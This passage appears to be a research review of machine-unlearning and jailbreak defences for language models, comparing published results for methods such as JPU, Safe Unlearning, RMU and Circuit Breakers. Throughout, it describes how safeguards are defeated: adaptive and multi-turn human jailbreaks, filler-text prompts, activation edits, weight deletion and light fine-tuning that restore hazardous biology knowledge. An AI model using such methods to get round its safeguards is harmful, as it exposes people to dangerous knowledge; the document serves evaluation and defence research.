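About 98% of these texts come from attack methods that also supplied JPU's training prompts. The researchers describe the training templates as held out from the test, so the exact texts may differ, but the training prompts and MIX-JAIL use the same 50 questions. The rival methods did not have this advantage. Safe Unlearning, for instance, uses no jailbreak prompts in training. The result shows that JPU works well against familiar kinds of attack on familiar questions, but it is weaker evidence about new attacks or questions.

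Results from a smaller experiment on Llama-2 are somewhat reassuring. After JPU, prompts from Jailbroken, the one source left out of the training, succeeded only 3.19% of the time. The researchers don't report that source's success rate on the original model, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Success rates also differed greatly even between two attacks used in training. GPTFuzzer templates succeeded 0.08% of the time, while ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it inside another task, succeeded 12.51% of the time.

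The judge may have favoured JPU as well. The JPU paper names no judge but reports measuring success in the same way as the CKU paper, which searched for refusal phrases. This search recognises the standard refusals that JPU teaches, but it would count the nonsensical output of Circuit Breaker models as successful attacks.

The over-refusal results are encouraging, since JPU refused fewer harmless questions than the original models did. But its rates may not be directly comparable with those of the other defences. XSTest has 250 harmless questions, so with one reply to each, every rate should be a multiple of 0.4%. This holds for the original models and JPU but not for the other defences in the table, whose rates may be averages of several runs or come from a different set of questions.

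### The same defence in different papers

The reported effect of Safe Unlearning on attack success rates varies widely between papers. The paper that introduced the method reports a fall from 67.8% to 0.8% on hand-written templates. SafeLLM reports a fall from 84.1% to 6.9% on Llama-2, while JPU reports almost no change on Llama-3, from 16.43% to 15.65%. Different attacks, judges and models could all contribute to the variation.

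Another likely reason is that the JPU team's version of Safe Unlearning changed the model less. It raised over-refusal on Llama-3 only from 3.2% to 5.44%, whereas over-refusal rose from 4% to 29.6% in the original experiments on Llama-3.1. A milder version would probably cause less over-refusal and provide less protection. Researchers who re-run a rival's method may not look for the best settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of each term in the loss.

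Success rates before unlearning can differ just as much between papers. With the role-play template AIM, Lu and colleagues measured a success rate of 19.6% on the original Llama-2 model and 0.6% after Eraser. The JPU team measured 3.27% and 0.77% with the same template and, it seems, the same 520 questions. The rates after Eraser are close, but because the starting rates are so far apart, Eraser reduced the success rate by about 97% in the first paper and about 76% in the second.

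New methods also tend to perform best in the papers that introduce them. Shi and colleagues, who developed CKU, report that it had the lowest attack success rate in most of their tests, but the SafeLLM and JPU teams each ranked it below their own method overall. Zhang and colleagues are an exception. In their tables, Circuit Breaker often did as well as or better than their own method, Safe Unlearning, and they didn't present Safe Unlearning as a major advance, which makes their comparison more credible.

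Papers can also overstate small differences in general ability. Shi and colleagues say CKU has a significant advantage in preserving the model's abilities, but in one of their comparisons it averaged 57.51% on five benchmarks, while Safe Unlearning averaged 57.38%. They suggest more cautiously that CKU's remaining failures come from harmful knowledge in the neurons it leaves unchanged. This is plausible because CKU freezes most of the neurons it identifies as useful, but an attack success rate alone can't confirm it.

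### Tests with fuzzed and wild-collected questions

Some newer studies report results on both GPTFuzzer material and material collected from the internet, but these tests can be less varied than they sound. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) uses 100 questions from GPTFuzzer and 217 from the collection by Shen and colleagues. It puts both sets into the same 20 jailbreak templates, giving suites of 2,000 and 4,340 prompts. If a model does better on one suite, the questions account for the difference, so the results can't show whether fuzzed templates are harder to resist than those collected from the internet. Some of the 20 templates come from automated and gradient-based attacks, but the study reuses them as fixed text.

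The templates and questions come from an earlier set of Safe Unlearning tests, and a model can do well on prompts from those tests without any unlearning. *Self-ReSET* trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It tested them on 200 prompts from the Safe Unlearning test set, 250 from WildJailbreak, and prompts from Fortress, an expert-written set about threats to national security and public safety. A separate safety classifier, LlamaGuard-3, judged the responses. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, converted to attack success rates.

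| Training | Safe Unlearning prompts | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 44.0% | 51.1% | 1.2% |
| STAR-1 | 4.1% | 25.0% | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| Self-ReSET | 2.0% | 4.9% | 22.8% | 3.6% |

STAR-1 fine-tunes a model on about 1,000 harmful requests with examples of safe reasoning. Self-ReSET uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to recover when its reasoning becomes unsafe. Neither is an unlearning method, yet both brought the success rate on the Safe Unlearning prompts below 5%. These results show that unlearning isn't necessary for a low rate on these prompts, but they don't show which approach works better, because the models and judge differ from those in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. STAR-1 was about six times as easy to jailbreak with WildJailbreak, and more than a fifth of the Fortress attacks still worked after Self-ReSET.

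## Testing whether the harmful knowledge is still in the model

A jailbreak test can show that a model has harmful knowledge much more easily than it can show that the knowledge is gone. One detailed, correct answer is usually enough to show that the model has the knowledge, unless the prompt gave the answer away, but even a thousand failed attempts show only that those prompts didn't work. Failures on a fixed suite of prompts are especially weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the prompts weren't written for the model being tested.

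Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, use a stricter standard, under which unlearning fails if any method can recover much of the lost performance, either without changing the model's weights or by changing them using data almost unrelated to the missing knowledge. They limit the data because training a model on the missing material could teach it the subject again.

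Tests for remaining harmful knowledge need different levels of access to the model. Some use only better prompts, some use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, and the most intrusive ones change its activations or weights.

### Attacks built for the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In all the automated attacks, a program proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better prompts. In the version that worked best against jailbreak defences, a language model is trained by reinforcement learning to write the prompts. The researchers used a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each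 defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

Ten of the 12 defences mainly address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks. The learned attack succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers.

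Zhang and colleagues compared Safe Unlearning with Circuit Breakers. In their tests, no attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded more than 7% of the time on Llama or 19% on Mistral. Three of those attacks adapted to the model, but they were general-purpose tools that nobody had redesigned for this defence, so they may have been poorly suited to it. Nasr and colleagues criticise testing defences this way.

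An attack optimised against an automatic judge may end up fooling the judge instead of the model, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successes by hand. Judge errors therefore probably don't explain the 100% success rate. But none of the 12 defences is designed to remove a whole body of knowledge. The result shows that an attacker can get around disturbed representations, which is a reason to doubt similar methods such as RMU, though it isn't a direct test of them.

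### Human testers

People can find weaknesses that automated searches miss. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack defended models through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Other people reviewed the apparent successes, and GPT-4o then removed any that it classified as harmless. The table compares the testers' results with those of automated attacks on three defences, all applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

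| Defence | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 0% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 34.2% | 29.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

RR is the training method behind Circuit Breakers. LAT trains a model to behave safely while something disturbs its activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful reply. A developer who tested RR only with GPTFuzzer would have found two failures in 240 requests, while the human testers found 124.

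The gap between the human and automated results reflects differences in the test setup as well as human ingenuity. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one message, while all six automated attacks used only one. The human testers also had several attempts and could change the temperature. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly. Even so, the result seriously undermines any claim of safety based on single-message attacks, because real users can hold a conversation.

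The testers' comments also help explain RR's low automated rates. They reported that particular words made the model produce gibberish, and that it then kept doing so for the rest of the conversation. One complained that even a general question about what doctors do could trigger this once the reply mentioned disease. The defence irritated innocent users and patient attackers could still beat it, but GPTFuzzer's attack success rate didn't reveal either problem.

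In the newer study, Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69% of them. The scenarios involved prompt injection, so the results support the general case for human testing more than any conclusion about unlearning.

### Scoring knowledge with multiple-choice questions

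Jailbreak success depends on both the knowledge stored in a model and whether the model refuses to reveal it. Most recovery tests isolate the knowledge by using WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The version that Łucki and colleagues used has 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, each with four options.

Researchers usually count the multiple-choice letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This can reveal knowledge in a model that would refuse the question in an open-ended reply.

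Guessing gives about 25%, and luck can move the score by about 2.4 percentage points either way on the biology questions, so anything from 22.6% to 27.4% is compatible with guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

and therefore

k = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, scored 64.4% on the biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after RMU. Corrected for random guessing, the share of answers it knew fell from about 53% to about 7%. The estimate is rough, because a model that can rule out one option will guess better than chance.

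If a new prompt raises the score again without containing any information about the answers, the extra correct answers must come from something the model kept, because its weights haven't changed. A large recovery is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge is still in the model, but a failed recovery has several possible explanations.

### The same questions under altered prompts

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* applied one white-box and two black-box attacks to models treated with five unlearning methods. The white-box attack is a version of GCG that Łucki and colleagues adapted to unlearning. The black-box attacks are Dialogue Injection Attack (DIA) and Crescendo, which works over several messages. The table shows some of the biology accuracy figures.

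| Model and method | No attack | GCG (white-box) | DIA | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.13% | – | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | 27.42% | 62.45% | 24.74% | 24.74% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26.08% | 60.09% | 24.67% | 24.67% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 24.98% | 28.12% | 25.69% | 24.82% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.91% | – | – | – |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 26.63% | 49.25% | 45.80% | 54.05% |
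| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.66% | 36.37% | 30.87% | 26.08% |

OrthoGrad is designed to preserve a model's other abilities by removing the part of each unlearning update that would interfere with the retain set. On Llama, it brought accuracy down almost to chance, but the white-box attack then recovered about 84% of the lost accuracy, so most of the knowledge was evidently still in the model. Before the attack, OrthoGrad, SimNPO and RMU had looked about equally successful.

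The two black-box attacks recovered nothing from the OrthoGrad model, so the knowledge may be out of reach for someone who can only send it messages, at least with these attacks. But white-box access isn't always the greater threat. Crescendo, which needs only a conversation, was the most successful attack on the Zephyr model treated with ELM, a method that trains a model to answer like a novice in the chosen subject.

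Some of the failed attacks may not show that the knowledge is gone, however. In tests that placed example questions before the real one, the Llama models treated with RMU and SimNPO repeatedly scored exactly 24.67%, which is consistent with choosing the same letter every time. The OrthoGrad model's accuracy on harmless biology questions also fell from 38% to exactly 25% when examples came first. The longer prompts seem to have confused these models, so they could have scored low even if they still had the knowledge.

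On both models, RMU's highest score under any of the three attacks was lower than that of any other method, but both models also became worse at answering harmless questions. On Llama, RMU lowered the MMLU score from 60% to 40%, and the model answered only 26 of 100 harmless questions on topics close to the hazardous material. The Zephyr version kept nearly all of its MMLU score but fell from 98 to 47 on the same 100 questions. GPT-5.2 wrote these questions and no biologist checked them, but a drop from 98 to 47 is too large to dismiss. The questions can't be very difficult, since the original Llama model answered all 100 correctly.

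RMU's measured resistance also depends on who runs the attack. RMU's developers reported that ordinary GCG didn't work on it at all. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* later reached 36.37% with the white-box method on the public Zephyr model, and Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% on the same weights with their own version of that method. A developer who saw only the lower figure would have been too confident in the model.

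Attackers' prompts can also inflate the score. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* dropped PAIR from its final results because the model writing the prompts kept putting clues to the answers in them. A rise in accuracy would then partly reflect the attacking model's knowledge. The white-box attack largely avoids this problem because it uses the same text for every question. Łucki and colleagues developed theirs on only six questions, so it could hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand others.

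Recovery doesn't always require optimisation. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods with simple prompt changes, such as translating the questions or turning them into poems. Most of the changes had little effect. But adding Hindi filler text before the questions raised the accuracy of a Zephyr model treated with ELM from around 30% to 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%. The filler contained no biology, so the answers must have come from the model.

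To test whether the models still contained the knowledge, Jang and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct answer from a model's hidden states. Adding the filler text let the probes predict many answers from the ELM model that they couldn't predict without it. The probes found almost nothing in the RMU model. This is some evidence that RMU removed the knowledge, but probes detect information only in a simple form, and RMU might just have scrambled it.

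The format of the answers matters too. When Jang and colleagues let the RMU model write its answer, only about 40% of its replies were one of the four letters, and around 40% of those were correct. They gave every other reply the 25% expected from guessing. The overall score was therefore about

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%

which looks close to chance although the model did noticeably better on the questions it answered properly. ELM reached almost the same total in a different way, with about 90% of its answers in the right format but only around 30% of them correct. Across the methods, scores based on written letters and on probabilities were similar, so Jang and colleagues doubt that formatting hides much knowledge in general. The RMU figures are a good reason to report the share of valid answers anyway.

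Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, tested their own method, SSPU, on cybersecurity questions that were each rewritten in four ways, including as a hypothetical and as part of a story. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into simpler features, and SSPU uses the features linked to the unwanted subject to decide which weight changes to allow. The model's accuracy after SSPU was 23.91% on the original questions and at most 25% on the rewritten ones. Accuracy rose from 29.94% to between 33% and 42% under a rival method that suppresses features while the model runs, without changing its weights.

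The result is hard to interpret because the original model, Gemma-2-2b-it, had little knowledge to remove or recover. It scored only 37.59%, about 13 points above chance. The rival's best result is also higher than the original model's score on the original wording, which suggests that some of the rewritten questions were easier. Testing the original model on the rewritten questions would show how much easier. The four rewritings were also fixed, so SSPU has passed a test much like a small suite of jailbreaks collected in the wild, but it has not been tested against an attack designed for it.

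### Undoing unlearning inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to remove the suppression directly. Łucki and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO), with refusal training by DPO. They applied all three to Zephyr-7B and then tried to recover its original biology score of 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
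|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Removing a direction from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous texts | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

For the second row, the researchers measured the average shift that unlearning had caused in the model's hidden states at each layer, then cancelled it while the model ran. RMU's score returned to its original level. This suggests that RMU did little more than push the hidden states towards a random vector. The facts remained in the weights, and later layers could use them again once the push was cancelled.

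Deleting weights is equally informative because it can't add facts. Removing 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score by 24 points, so those weights were apparently blocking knowledge the model still had.

The test is meant to find out whether the harmful knowledge survived unlearning. The average shift can't contain the answers to hundreds of separate questions, so the unlearned model must have supplied them. This holds even though the researchers needed the original model to measure the shift, and anyone who has the original has no reason to attack the unlearned version. They also developed a variant that works without the original.

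In these tests, RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training, while NPO was harder. The NPO results are the closest evidence on Safe Unlearning, because Safe Unlearning's penalty on harmful replies extends NPO. None of these recovery studies tested Safe Unlearning itself, and its forget set contained general harmful replies, not specialist biology. Still, an NPO model regained about two-thirds of its lost accuracy from ten harmless texts, which is a strong reason to test Safe Unlearning in the same way.

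### How quickly fine-tuning restores the knowledge

The largest comparison comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved each model at eight points during training. With one more public model, they had 65 to test. They attacked each with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, including disturbing the activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning.

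To choose the best version for each method, they calculated an unlearning score:

score = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] ÷ (W − 0.25)

W and W′ are the model's accuracy on WMDP before and after unlearning. U and U′ are its general ability before and after, measured as a weighted average in which MT-Bench counts for half and two multiple-choice tests count for a quarter each. A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on the hazardous questions and has lost no general ability. For RR, WMDP accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability fell by about 0.01, so the score is (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96.

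The table gives WMDP accuracy for the best version of each method.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
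| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

The best prompts raised RR's accuracy by two points, while tampering raised it by 40, so RR would look almost perfect in a test that used only prompts. The prompt results agree with those of Jang and colleagues, who found that ELM was the only one of the same eight methods that was clearly vulnerable to simple rewording. Resistance to prompts and loss of knowledge are evidently separate properties, and these methods did much more to make the models resist prompts than to remove their knowledge.

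Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single update based on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its accuracy by more than ten points. But TAR had also reduced the model's MT-Bench score from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, and the model's output was often not fluent, so its resistance to tampering is of little practical use.

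Some of these attacks used papers from the hazardous field, which might have taught the model facts instead of uncovering what it already knew. The speed of recovery makes that unlikely to be the main explanation. A few dozen papers cover only a small part of the benchmark's questions, and one update is very little training. The harmless texts that Łucki and colleagues used are stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. They came from WMDP's retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by design, and 1,000 of them restored the original accuracy under all three methods.

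To separate the two explanations completely, researchers could give the same fine-tuning to a model that had never learned the material. If its score barely changed while the unlearned model's score rose sharply, the difference would be a good measure of hidden knowledge. The logic is the same as comparing an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch, but the test requires control over the original training data, which few researchers have for models of this size.

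### Whether tampering predicts jailbreaks

Che and colleagues argue that tampering is useful even for testing models that attackers can't tamper with. No one can try every prompt, so the worst behaviour found with prompts is only a lower limit on the worst behaviour possible. A tampering test may give a more cautious estimate.

In one study of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of them. Fine-tuning also matched or exceeded a set of private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 models. Most of the research team couldn't see the details of those private attacks. If light fine-tuning fails to restore a model's knowledge, known kinds of prompt attack will probably fail too.

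High accuracy after tampering doesn't mean that prompts can recover as much knowledge. Tampering raised RR's accuracy to 66%, but no prompt in the study raised it above 28%. A developer who used the tampering result to predict accuracy under those prompts would greatly overestimate it.

Milder tampering gives a better idea of which models are more vulnerable to prompts. Disturbing the activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to recover more harmful knowledge from those models. Including tampering attacks improved predictions only modestly. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case results was 0.77 when all four used prompts and 0.83 when some were tampering attacks.

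In a statistical analysis, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked. Different attacks therefore seem to exploit related weaknesses, which helps explain why one attack's success can predict another's. But the 65 models are much less varied than they may appear, because they share one base model and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other base models may behave differently.

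They also tested nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained for refusal, and scored the replies with StrongREJECT. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to work better than prompt attacks. With only nine models, though, they found no clear evidence that the tampering results could predict which models were most vulnerable to their five prompt attacks.

### Who can tamper with a model

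A chatbot's users can't edit its weights, so harmful knowledge left in the model does no harm through the interface if nobody can extract it there. RMU's designers assumed black-box access, as Łucki and colleagues acknowledge, and it may be unfair to fault the method for failing against attackers who have access to the weights. If a company serves a model only through an interface, the 24.74% that black-box attacks reached on the OrthoGrad model is more relevant to its users than the 62.45% from the white-box attack.

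The reply is a good one for many closed models, but it has limits. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data, so customers can change weights they can't see. Che and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. The provider can screen the data, but fine-tuning on harmless biology texts recovered the knowledge, which suggests that screening for dangerous content may not be enough. Someone could also steal or leak the weights. An attacker may also use full access to an open model to develop a prompt, then try it on a similar closed model.

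Once a model's weights are openly released, anyone can download them, fine-tune them on a rented computer and share the result, and the developer can't withdraw the model or block the user. The WMDP tests described here all used models with open weights, so tampering is a realistic threat for this kind of model. Yet according to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't include tampering attacks.

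Unlearning can protect an open model only if the developer applies it before the first release. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is already public, so an attacker who wants its knowledge of biology can download the original instead of an unlearned version. The published experiments are therefore useful only as tests of the methods.

Unlike an outside attacker, the developer of a closed model also has the weights and can run a few steps of fine-tuning with little compute. Che and colleagues compare this kind of test to designing a building for several times its expected load. If fine-tuning restores the knowledge, the developer learns that the model's safety depends on nobody finding the right prompt. That may be acceptable for a low-risk subject, or for a service that also monitors its users and filters replies, but the developer shouldn't claim that the knowledge has been removed.

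### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

These accuracy figures measure how often the model gives the highest probability to the right letter, so they are not attack success rates in the sense of harmful replies. OrthoGrad's score rose to 62.45%, but the model may have been willing to explain all, some or none of the answers it got right. A refusal-trained model that declines every question can have the same score, because the scoring ignores what the model would write.

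Answering multiple-choice questions is easier for a model than helping someone make a weapon. The options supply the technical terms, and the model only has to recognise the right one or rule out the others. To help make a weapon, it would have to recall the facts without seeing them in the question, put the steps in order and notice mistakes. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for this ability, so a model could recover its full score and still write poor instructions.

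A harmful reply can also be poor evidence of retained knowledge, since judges may accept wrong instructions and many harmful requests need no specialist knowledge. If a model like the one in Safe Unlearning gives more harmful replies after an attack, the attack could therefore have restored its tendency to produce harmful text, even if some technical facts are gone.

Li, Han and colleagues came closer to measuring both at once. They rewrote 43 of WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions as open-ended ones and asked them of a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that had undergone RMU. Testers spent a total of 240 hours trying to get answers. The researchers graded the replies themselves because the HarmBench classifier's instructions weren't suitable for specialist biology.

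The human testers' success rate was 39.6 percentage points higher than the best automated attack's and 25.6 points higher than the combined rate of all six automated attacks. On 43 questions, these gaps amount to about 17 and 11 extra answers. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity, so they probably did not feed the model the answers. RMU had left at least some usable knowledge in the model, and people could reach it through ordinary conversation, without tampering with it.

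They still found this harder than jailbreaking any of the defences on HarmBench, despite having no time limit for each question. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that attackers with training in biology might do better. RMU may also have made some answers truly unavailable, or the original model may never have known them. The original model's multiple-choice accuracy was only about 70% in the tests by Che and colleagues, and some of that came from guessing.

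Asking the original model and a fine-tuned copy of the unlearned model the same open-ended questions would help separate these possibilities. If both can write a correct answer but the unlearned model can't, the unlearning only suppressed the knowledge. If fine-tuning restores the right multiple-choice letter but not the written answer, the model has kept enough to recognise the fact but perhaps not enough to help anyone use it.
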